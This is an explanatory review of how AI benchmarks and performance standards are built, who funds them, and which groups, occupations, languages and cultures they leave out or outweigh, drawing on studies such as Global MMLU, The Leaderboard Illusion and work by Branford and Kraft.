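# Whose interests performance standards and benchmarks represent, and who they exclude

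## What benchmarks and standards are, and which choices go into them

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare systems on a task or an ability. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) trace the word to land surveying in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* A "bench mark" was a groove that supported a levelling rod, so that surveyors could measure heights from a known point. In the 1960s, computer buyers began to run the same program on rival machines before choosing one. From the mid-1980s, IBM and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, applied the practice to speech recognition and machine translation. Competing teams worked from the same data and sent their methods to a referee for scoring. Researchers who had seen new results about twice a year could now run an evaluation every hour.

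In computing, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric, which together represent a task or a set of abilities, and which a community of researchers has adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. Many later writers use this definition. Anyone can write test questions, but they become a benchmark and gain influence when other people start using them to compare systems.

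The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. An answer usually counts as correct if it agrees with a reference answer (also called a "gold answer" or "ground truth"), which is the answer the benchmark's makers treat as correct. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score or by users' votes. A threshold is the cut-off at which a score counts as a match, an alert or a pass. A performance standard is a published requirement for how to test a product and, often, what result it must reach. Failing a standard can keep a product off the market, while a low place on a leaderboard damages a company's prestige and may lose it customers.

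Developers run benchmarks throughout the making of a model because benchmarks are an inexpensive way to check whether a change has helped. Buyers consult the scores when they choose a model. Regulators have started to rely on them too. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, expect benchmarks to play a significant role in showing that high-risk systems meet the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. In the United States, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the national standards institute, NIST, about its draft guidance of January 2026, invites comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers as well as technical staff. Journalists also use leaderboards to report on the state of AI, and Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, count them among the people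 who keep the scores in circulation.

These users differ in how much they trust benchmark scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States. Academics generally found public benchmarks good enough for tracking research progress, but people in product and policy jobs often found them inadequate for real decisions, and some built their own internal tests. A low score could stop a model from being used, but a high score did not guarantee its use. People whom a public benchmark overlooks therefore depend a good deal on the buyer to run further checks that take them into account.

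### Six choices in one test

A hypothetical company has built a chatbot that people can consult about symptoms. It recommends going to an emergency department, seeing a doctor this week, or staying at home. Somebody wants to know whether it is safe.

Who that somebody is matters first. Suppose it is a health insurer. Its members all have access to a doctor, and its main worry is needless emergency visits, so the test concentrates on those. People without insurance may use the same chatbot in place of a doctor, and for them the dangerous error is the opposite one, advice to stay at home when they should not. They have no say in the test. (Popular real benchmarks come predominantly from elite Western institutions, by Branford and Kraft's account.)

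Next the insurer's contractor needs questions with known answers, and medical licensing exams offer plenty. But an exam question describes the patient as a doctor would, with the relevant facts already selected and named. This disadvantages people with little medical vocabulary, because a chatbot can do very well on the exam and still fail a man who writes only that his arm feels heavy.

Then someone has to judge which recommendation was right, and competent people can disagree. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a way of testing triage chatbots, which sort patients by urgency, in Kenya, South Africa and India. It records one such dispute from Kenya, where a chatbot had sent a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of to emergency care. The evaluation team scored this as "one tier below" the right answer, while the clinical lead of the local deployment called it "a miss". If the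 milder judgement is used, the error looks small in the results, and women with gynaecological emergencies bear the risk.

Because testing an unproven chatbot on sick people is risky, the contractor has a language model play the patients. Each simulated patient follows a persona, a short written description of who the patient is and what is wrong. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which sets out a test for mental-health chatbots, lists ten personas and explicitly leaves young people out of the first version because judging safety for them raises many additional considerations. If the contractor does the same, its test won't cover teenagers. Groups that do have a persona may still be portrayed inaccurately. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were unusually polite and prone to asking questions, and that relying on them gave inaccurate estimates of how well systems worked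 for actual users and hid differences between demographic groups.

Another choice is how to combine the scores. Suppose the test has 1,000 cases, 40 of which concern people with kidney disease, for whom some common painkillers are risky. The chatbot gets 900 of the other 960 cases right. If it also gets all 40 kidney cases right, it scores 94%. If it gets all 40 wrong, it still scores 90%, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether it got every kidney case right or every one wrong. Branford and Kraft cite an experiment by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi in which averaging over an uneven set of topics hid weak results on the topics with little coverage, and they expect the same to hold for groups of people.

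The last choice is the pass mark. The insurer sets it at 90%, so a chatbot that fails every kidney patient still passes. The accuracy needed also depends on the task. The machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, observed that 80% might do for sorting irises, but a person might want 99% or more for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. A stricter limit on missed emergencies will make the chatbot more cautious, so it will send more people to hospital unnecessarily. This is hardest on people who live hours from the nearest hospital.

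### Absent or outweighed

The test serves both the teenagers and the kidney patients badly, but in different ways. It includes no teenagers, so nobody knows whether the chatbot treats them well. It does include kidney patients, and the results show that the chatbot treats them badly, but this is hard to see when their cases are combined with the other 960. Someone with access to the results can fix that in an afternoon by reporting the kidney cases separately. Covering teenagers requires new test cases and someone to pay for them.

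In March 2026, eighteen US civil-society groups led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) responded to the NIST draft. The alliance had tested the guidance on language models that recommend homes to buyers, looking for racial bias and for "steering", the practice of directing buyers of different races to different neighbourhoods. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) argues that the highest-stakes decisions come at the very start, in defining what to measure and why. It says steering and other location-based discrimination have gone largely unmeasured because the field has not yet turned such concerns into test criteria, rather than because of faults in any particular benchmark. The signatories are advocates and want public money for new tests, but their central claim is easy to check by looking for a widely used benchmark for steering.

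A group can also fall between the two kinds of exclusion. Forty kidney cases are enough to show that the chatbot performs very badly on them, but not to measure its performance precisely. If it got 20 of them right, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. With only four cases, the benchmark would include the group but have too few cases to give a useful measure of performance.

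### Whether the test measures what it is meant to

A test could include everyone, weigh them fairly and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea from the social sciences into the debate about fair computing. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a defendant's risk of reoffending. People measure it through observable stand-ins, and every choice of stand-in rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms critics attribute to biased systems arise from a mismatch between construct and stand-in.

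Jacobs and Wallach's clearest example is a kind of model used in US health care to choose patients for extra-support programmes. The construct is how much a patient would benefit. The designers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and that these patients would also have the highest costs. But a patient with poor access to care has lower costs than an equally sick patient with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach draw on, found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. Cost was an accurate enough record of spending but a bad measure of need, and the error disadvantaged Black patients.

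Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. For the health chatbot they come to roughly these checks:

- Face validity: do the scores look plausible to a doctor?
- Content validity: do the test cases cover all of giving safe advice, and nothing else?
- Convergent validity: do the scores agree with other, already validated tests of safe advice?
- Discriminant validity: or do they really track something different, such as fluent writing?
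- Predictive validity: do they relate to facts outside the test, such as later hospital admissions?
- Hypothesis validity: do they bear out interesting ideas about what makes advice safe?
- Consequential validity: what happens to people once someone starts using the scores?

None of these has a yes-or-no answer. Validity comes in degrees, and people have to argue for it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers make benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the plainly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers answered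 21 questions about each article.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, which leaves about 41% with a definition that most people in the field would accept. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Like the contractor who borrowed exam questions, the makers of 12.3% of the benchmarks drew their items solely from whatever data were easily available, and the makers of another 27.0% did so in part. These figures are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately, and the review leaves out tests that companies release without going through a conference. Bean and colleagues recommend that makers of benchmarks define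 the phenomenon, measure only that, sample representative items, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for models having already seen the questions, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the test's validity. Their recommendation on statistics includes reporting who the raters are when humans rate the answers.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested validity directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the resulting rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models similarly, but agreement among the bias benchmarks was often weak. BBQ, for example, is a set of questions about social stereotypes. One question is roughly, "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model with a gender bias may answer "John", but so may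 a model that is bad at reasoning. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. A buyer may therefore mistake better reasoning for greater fairness, which leaves the people the test was meant to protect no better off. Weak agreement alone does not prove the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several distinct things, but in that case a single score for it is hard to defend.

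### Value judgements and the case for narrow tests

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) use the history of IQ testing to argue that better measurement cannot remove the need for value judgments. "Intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and praises a person. Which abilities count as intelligence therefore depends partly on which abilities people think worth having. Some psychologists have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence statistically, as the hidden factor that best explains why people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this leaves the boundaries of the more specific abilities unsettled, and that no statistic can decide which findings matter.

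Researchers find value judgements at three points in machine-learning benchmarks. The first is the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, a set of English-language tests, averages eight tasks into one score as a measure of progress in language understanding. The later HELM suite adds the detection of toxic language, and its makers openly treat the selection of tasks as a choice about what is good for society. The second is the choice of which kind of validity to insist on. Defenders of IQ tests point out that scores predict health, schooling and careers, which people care about. Makers of benchmarks likewise have to decide which real-world results their scores should predict. The third is path dependence. If schools give more resources to pupils with high scores, those pupils do better later, which makes the test look more accurate than it was. Benchmarks can similarly steer money towards the types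 of model that already do well on them.

The comparison between IQ tests and benchmarks is limited because a low IQ score can hurt the person who gets it, whereas a benchmark ranks software. Any harm to people comes through the products that others build or buy because of the ranking. The argument shows that someone made each choice and could have made it differently, not that any given choice is wrong.

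Defenders of benchmarks can accept all this and still argue that a narrow test does no harm if its makers state its scope. Critics largely agree. Raji and colleagues object to tests that claim to capture general ability, and recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but question reading its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general. By the same reasoning, the insurer could publish its chatbot test as one that covers adults with common complaints, and nobody would have grounds to feel misled.

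That answer deals with misreading only if the statement of scope is reported with the score, and often it isn't. In 2021 Microsoft described a model's above-human result on SuperGLUE as an important milestone toward general AI, a claim that goes far beyond the benchmark's eight language tasks. Gaps also remain after they are disclosed. The VERA-MH team said openly that it had left out young people, and a careful buyer can act on that. But if every team finds the same group too complicated for a first version, that group goes untested everywhere, even if they all disclose the omission. NFHA describes much the same situation in housing, where discrimination goes largely unmeasured even though no single benchmark is at fault.

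## Who builds and pays for AI benchmarks

For years, most of the benchmarks researchers used came from a few institutions. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) counted dataset uses in Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked machine-learning papers to their datasets, and assigned each dataset to the institution of its last author. More than half of the 43,140 uses were of datasets from twelve institutions, all elite and most Western. They also calculated a Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if papers drew equally on every institution and 1 if they all drew on the same one. It had risen above 0.80. The Gini coefficient for income in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's data, was 0.63.

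In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) found that the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% together. In computer vision, the top 5% appeared in as many papers as all the rest.

In most research areas that Koch and colleagues examined, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other areas, yet most papers used the borrowed ones. Making a test for an overlooked group therefore achieves little unless other people adopt it.

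In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of the eight leading datasets. Those four accounted for about a third of all dataset uses in the field. Koch and colleagues point out that such funders may care less about privacy than the people in the photographs do. One of the four, MS-Celeb-1M, was withdrawn after a controversy over privacy.

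### Companies choose their own tests

These counts describe academic papers up to 2021. Developers now announce models mainly in press releases and blog posts, where they choose which scores to show. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded 231 benchmarks in 139 model releases by eleven developers in 2025. Of the people who wrote those benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers, the industry share was 64.5%. Counting authors gives extra weight to benchmarks with long author lists. Developers reported their models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created themselves, more than half of which dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

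Researchers used to concentrate on the same few datasets, but developers now use many different benchmarks. Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted, 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in a single release. This makes it harder to compare models and gives each company more freedom to pick tests that suit it. None of the 231 tested for safety or for bias, such as how a model portrays race or gender. Developers usually put such results in model cards, more technical documents that the count left out, so someone who reads only the announcement will not learn how a model treats different groups.

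Criticism of a benchmark's quality seems to have little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the reference answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came afterwards.

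### Men, Americans and missing annotators

For *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) read the papers behind 30 question-answering and reading-comprehension benchmarks and analysed the contents of 20 of the benchmarks. They chose the 30 by citations and by how often leading models' reports used them. Researchers from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, co-wrote 13 of the 30 papers, and researchers from the University of Washington co-wrote eight.

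Much less is known about the annotators, the people who wrote or labelled the questions. Half the benchmarks used workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of the 29 papers that involved human annotators, 17 gave no demographic details, and none gave age, gender or ethnicity. The few that named a country or region all named the United States, Canada or North America.

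Kraft and colleagues matched the people and places in the benchmark questions to entries in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. Men clearly outnumbered women in all the benchmarks built on Wikipedia. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". Its questions included a man working on a sculpture and a woman who had finished the washing. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions taken from Google searches, 56% of the locations were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom. All but one of the 30 benchmarks were in English only.

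The exact proportions are uncertain. When Kraft and colleagues checked a sample by hand, more than a third of their matching software's links were wrong, and Wikidata has its own gaps. But the word search, which doesn't depend on that software, showed an imbalance in the same direction. It is harder to say what the proportions should be. Kraft and colleagues took equal representation as the ideal because the benchmarks' makers had given no other target. For DROP, a reading test built partly from reports of American football games, a surplus of men follows from the subject, so the question is why a general reading test should rely on football. WinoGrande, another test of everyday reasoning, was checked for gender bias by its makers and had one of the most balanced gender ratios.

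Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the makers' backgrounds had caused the skew, because the makers disclosed too little about themselves in their papers. But non-profit and university researchers wrote many of these benchmarks, so excluding companies would not by itself have balanced the questions.

### FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the developers they evaluate pay them or buy other services from them. Two disputes show how this can happen.

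FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians with funding from OpenAI. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

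In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied to the criticism. He said Epoch AI had made a mistake in not being more open, and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, but said a separate set that OpenAI had not seen would let Epoch AI check results independently. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the publicly released o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. The released model differed from the December one, and OpenAI had used more computing power in its own test, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Still, outsiders had to rely on a verbal promise between the test's maker and its funder, which is a poor basis for trusting a score.

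The second dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Shivalika Singh and colleagues published in April 2025, found that a few large developers could privately test several variants of a model and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. In the paper's experiments, training on even a limited amount of Arena data produced relative gains of up to 112% on questions like the Arena's. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on the leaderboard.

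Private testing can inflate a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, and chance moves each one's score up or down by about 10 points. The highest score will typically be about 20 points above the variants' true level, an advantage that a developer with one entry doesn't have.

The Arena's operators rejected the paper's conclusions. Ion Stoica, one of the founders, said the paper contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The operators argued that it is not unfair for one developer to submit more models than another, because any developer may submit them, and that they publish scores only for models that developers release. The second argument has some merit, because a lucky score fades as a released model collects new votes. But the developer has still had 27 chances to learn what voters like, and permission to submit many models helps little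 if a lab can afford to train only one variant. Branford and Kraft add that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

Both disputes are mainly about fairness between developers and the reliability of scores. Neither is evidence that a particular group of users received worse service, although a ranking that rewards pleasing the Arena's volunteer voters depends on who volunteers.

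### Which human work gets tested

Of the 15 benchmarks that developers highlighted most widely in 2025, ten include mathematics and three test coding. Even the tests of "general" knowledge lean towards science. GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark, consists of chemistry (47%), physics (43%) and biology (10%) questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. Across the five leading general-knowledge benchmarks, Baack and colleagues found that 7.3% of questions cover law and 3.1% cover art and design. Most of the subject headings are university subjects, and work such as cooking, driving or caring for an elderly person has no heading of its own.

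Convenience explains part of this. A mathematics competition comes with ready-made questions and agreed answers, whereas a care assistant's good work is hard to capture in a dataset.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, is based on jobs instead of school subjects. Experienced professionals wrote its tasks, which cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Within each sector, OpenAI selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This rule leaves out cleaners, cooks, builders and most other people who work with their hands. It also makes low-paid occupations less likely to be included, unless they employ very many people.

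Being left out of benchmarks is not always a disadvantage. Baack and colleagues argue that developers often choose benchmarks that imply their models could replace human labour. The makers of MMMU, a test that combines text and images, say they want to track progress towards AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. Such scores help employers decide what to automate, while employees might prefer a test of whether the software makes their jobs easier or safer. People in untested jobs may be glad that developers are focusing on other jobs. But if their employers buy AI tools anyway, these workers will have little evidence about how well the tools work.

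### Is this oppression?

Branford and Kraft argue that current benchmarking is unjust as well as flawed. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described oppression as something that ordinary social processes can produce without anyone intending it. Young distinguished five "faces" of oppression. Branford and Kraft apply four of them and set aside the fifth, violence:

- Exploitation: many researchers work to raise scores on a few tests, while rich companies turn the resulting improvements into products and prestige. The people who write and label test items often have low and unstable pay.
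- Marginalisation: labs without large computing budgets cannot compete, and work on less widely used languages gets little attention. Skewed tests also reward models that serve overlooked groups badly.
- Powerlessness: users have to rely on scores that they cannot check or challenge, and researchers have to pursue goals that others have set.
- Cultural imperialism: one group's idea of a good answer becomes the standard for everyone and appears neutral.

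Branford and Kraft follow the philosopher Maeve McKeown in calling the injustice "avoidable", meaning that powerful organisations could change the system but have not. They do not accuse most researchers of wrongdoing.

This argument's claims about who controls benchmarks are well supported. Koch and colleagues documented the concentration of datasets, and Baack and colleagues documented the growing role of companies. Competing is also expensive. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Kraft and colleagues' content analysis supports the charge that popular tests treat Western subjects as the default.

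Branford and Kraft reason that data are expensive, so developers will not pay for material about Asia or Africa that does not raise their scores. This is plausible but less well supported, because they cite no study that changed a benchmark's content and then measured what developers collected or how well their models worked for people in those regions. The claim about powerlessness also needs qualifying, because some of the practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed distrusted public benchmarks and built their own tests, although an individual using a chatbot at home can hardly do the same.

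The argument also groups smaller labs with overlooked users, though their interests can diverge. A small lab may lose customers to a large one whose model is cheaper and works better for everybody, including people in poor countries. A small lab may also build a model that ignores those people just as much. Harm to the lab becomes harm to users only if the lab could have served some group better, benchmarks deprived it of money or attention it needed, and no larger developer filled the gap.

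Those conditions are most likely to hold for a team working on a language that large companies neglect. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a slower route, arguing that when one selection rule dominates a field, ideas that do not fit it cannot survive, including some that might later have proved useful. If they are right, users lose something, but nobody can say which users or how much.

Dave and colleagues simulated six developers and 51 types of customer, and compared benchmark scores with how well each model met customers' needs. Keeping test questions private narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers assumed that benchmarks reward different abilities from the ones customers value, so the simulation can suggest what effects such a mismatch has but not how large it is in reality. They present the simulation as a source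 of hypotheses.

### The case for letting developers pay

Good tests are expensive, and many people benefit from them without paying. The textbook *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, test data should be locked away, but researchers put them online for everyone, and the field advanced rapidly. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that small labs gain when a rich institution pays to collect and label data. Only a few institutions have access to some kinds of data, such as anonymised medical records or logs from self-driving cars.

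*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the economics of benchmarks. It defines a model's score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic error (for instance because the model has already seen the questions), ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. When B falls, the noise term grows and the score measures q less reliably. Validity falls as models improve, because a question that every good model answers correctly no longer distinguishes between them. Replacement questions have to be harder, and the experts who can write them are scarce and expensive.

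A private maker receives only a fraction, α, of the value that a valid test creates, and so invests too little. Suppose a new question costs $5,000 to write and is worth $20,000 to everyone who relies on the scores. If its maker can recover only a fifth of that value, or $4,000, nobody writes the question. (Esposito and Zhang take their evidence on the cost of expertise from micro1, a platform for expert labour that would itself gain from more spending on such tests.)

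AI developers have another reason to pay for benchmarks, since a high score on a respected test is good advertising. Without their money, there might be fewer difficult tests for anyone to use. But the same motive affects which tests they fund. A mathematics benchmark can help sell a model, while a test for racial steering in housing recommendations, like the one NFHA wants, would mostly risk embarrassing its funder, and the people it would protect rarely buy the software.

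A benchmark's need for money does not justify secrecy or privileged access. Hidden questions have an advantage, because models cannot learn them in advance, but *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that they also leave the owner in sole control of access, updates and scoring. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing the procedures, with independent oversight and sustained public funding. A developer could contribute to such a scheme without seeing the questions. Third-party evaluators have also proposed minimum conditions for independence. According to Dave and colleagues, these cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

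Paying for a test is also a way to steer research. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* advises anyone who wants to influence the field to define its metrics, and the centre has done this itself by helping to create Humanity's Last Exam. In principle, a tenants' group or a disability charity could do the same. Koch and colleagues recommend substantial funding for people at less wealthy institutions to build datasets. Their findings suggest that this money would also need to cover promotion and upkeep, since researchers had already built many datasets that few others used.

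## Which languages and places the test questions cover

AI benchmarks cover a small fraction of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) counts 219 languages in 51 multilingual benchmarks, about 3% of the total. The real number is somewhat higher, because the count leaves out some benchmarks. It includes no Oceanic languages, for example, but *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, includes Fijian.

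Many of the 219 languages are barely tested. Some appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check their results against a second one. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many, 48 languages (about 22%) and 36%. The ten languages with the most digital text typically have tests for 14 kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and safety. The 160 languages with the least text usually have tests for one to three, most often translation or sorting texts by sentiment. Uppadhyay and colleagues call safety testing in these languages "effectively nonexistent".

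Researchers call languages with little digital text "low-resource", however many speakers they have. Counting speakers instead of languages would make coverage look much better, because Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Swahili are among the most heavily tested.

English is the most common language even in benchmarks chosen because they cover other languages. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched papers from 2021 to 2024 for labelled test sets in languages other than English and kept 2,024 papers. It excluded English-only benchmarks, but English still appeared nearly 1,000 times. Institutions in China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States produced at least 40% of the benchmarks. News supplied 17% of the material and social media 13.3%, compared with 4.5% for health and 3.8% for law.

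Wu and colleagues also sorted 10,000 chatbot requests in each of six languages. Between 30% and 45% of the requests in each language were for help with writing. But two-thirds of the papers tested models only on tasks such as classification, in which the model picks an answer instead of writing one.

The two surveys report different shares of translated tests because they counted different things. Wu and colleagues counted each benchmark once and found that 61.4% used no translation. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted every pairing of a dataset with a language and found that 56% of those pairings were translations from English. If ten teams each write a test in their own language and an eleventh translates an English test into 40 languages, ten of the eleven tests are original, but 40 of the 50 pairings are translations. The count of pairings matters more to speakers of a little-tested language,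 since a translated test may be the only one they have.

### What translation leaves unchanged

When a translator puts an American school exam question into Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria, the reference answer stays the same. For example, the answer to "Which chamber of Congress approves treaties?" is still the US Senate. A model that answers correctly has shown that it can handle Yoruba and retrieve a fact about American government. A Nigerian teacher would be more likely to ask which chamber confirms Nigeria's ministers, but that question isn't in the Yoruba test because it wasn't in the English original. Developers can therefore raise the Yoruba score by training on more American facts, but not by training on more Nigerian ones.

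Developers have relied heavily on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including American history, law and accounting, compiled from English-language sources. Its questions on moral scenarios ask for judgements by "moral standards in the US", and a faithful translation keeps that instruction. Reading tests may also assume knowledge of Western literature, according to *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025).

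*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of MMLU depends on knowledge of a particular culture, a region or a dialect of English. It sampled 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people read each question in English. The readers tagged each question with the kind of knowledge, if any, that a correct answer required, and chose the culture or region from a list. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its readers gave it the same tag.

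By this rule, 792 questions, or 28%, were culturally sensitive. Knowledge of any culture or place counted, but most of it was Western. Among questions with a single culture tag, 86.5% were Western, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African. Among those with a single region tag, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. The share of sensitive questions ranged from about 3% in science and mathematics to 68% in the humanities.

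Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample and on each of its two parts. On the culturally neutral questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank from the whole-sample ranking, moving a combined 3.7 places. On the culturally sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, moving a combined 7.3 places. Singh and colleagues conclude that relying on translated MMLU distorts rankings.

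A simpler explanation for some of that difference is that the neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the overall ranking. The two parts also differ in subject. Humanities questions account for 56% of the sensitive part but only 10% of the neutral part, so a model that is good at history will rank higher on the sensitive part even if it knows little about other cultures. Because the sensitive questions are mostly about the United States, the model that scores highest on them in Hindi is the best at answering American questions in Hindi, which is of limited interest to most people in India.

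Global MMLU improves the translations and labels the culturally sensitive questions, so that developers can report scores on them separately from the rest. Reviewers changed 36.9% of the machine-translated items they checked. But the dataset still includes the American questions, in all 42 of its languages.

Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that local tests match users' judgments better than translated ones. They compared the rankings of 30 models on various benchmarks with the rankings from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 would mean no relationship. For Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for a benchmark built from real Chinese exams, compared with 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for a human-translated version.

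This comparison covers one language, and the Arena's voters are not a cross-section of Chinese speakers. Translated tests of science and mathematics also matched the Chinese votes better than the local exam did, at 0.82 and 0.86. So translation seems to do little harm when the subject is the same everywhere, as arithmetic is, but much more harm when the subject is a country's laws or history.

Translated tests also allow a fairer comparison between languages than local ones do. If a model answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Tamil, the language is the likely cause, provided the translation is sound. If different people wrote the English and Tamil tests, a gap in scores may reflect a difference in difficulty instead. Most measurements of the gap between languages therefore use translated tests.

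### How current models perform

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, plots the number of people who speak each language against the number of web addresses in that language. English has nearly half of all addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have few even though hundreds of millions of people speak them. The World Bank infers that models will work less well in those languages, but does not test any models. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) make the same argument in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, the longer World Bank chapter behind the analysis, and support it with a 2024 study. Since then, models have improved in many languages that have little text online, so a language's share of the web is only a rough guide to how well models handle it.

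Direct tests give a better picture, but the gap between a model's English score and its score in another language can be a misleading measure of progress. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives an example from a multiple-choice test. A very small model from Google's Gemma family had a gap of 2.7 percentage points, while a model 27 times larger had a gap of 6.4, even though the larger model did better in every language. The small model answered so few questions correctly in English that its score could not drop much in the others.

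Bajpai and colleagues therefore put each question to a model ten times in every language. They calculated the share of correct answers in the original language, *s*, and the average share in the other languages, *t*. They then fitted the line *t* = *m* × *s* across all the questions. If *m* is 1, the model does equally well in the original language and the others. If *m* is 0.8, the model answers correctly about 80% of the time in the other languages on questions it always gets right in English. The larger Gemma model had an *m* of 0.77 and the smaller one 0.58.

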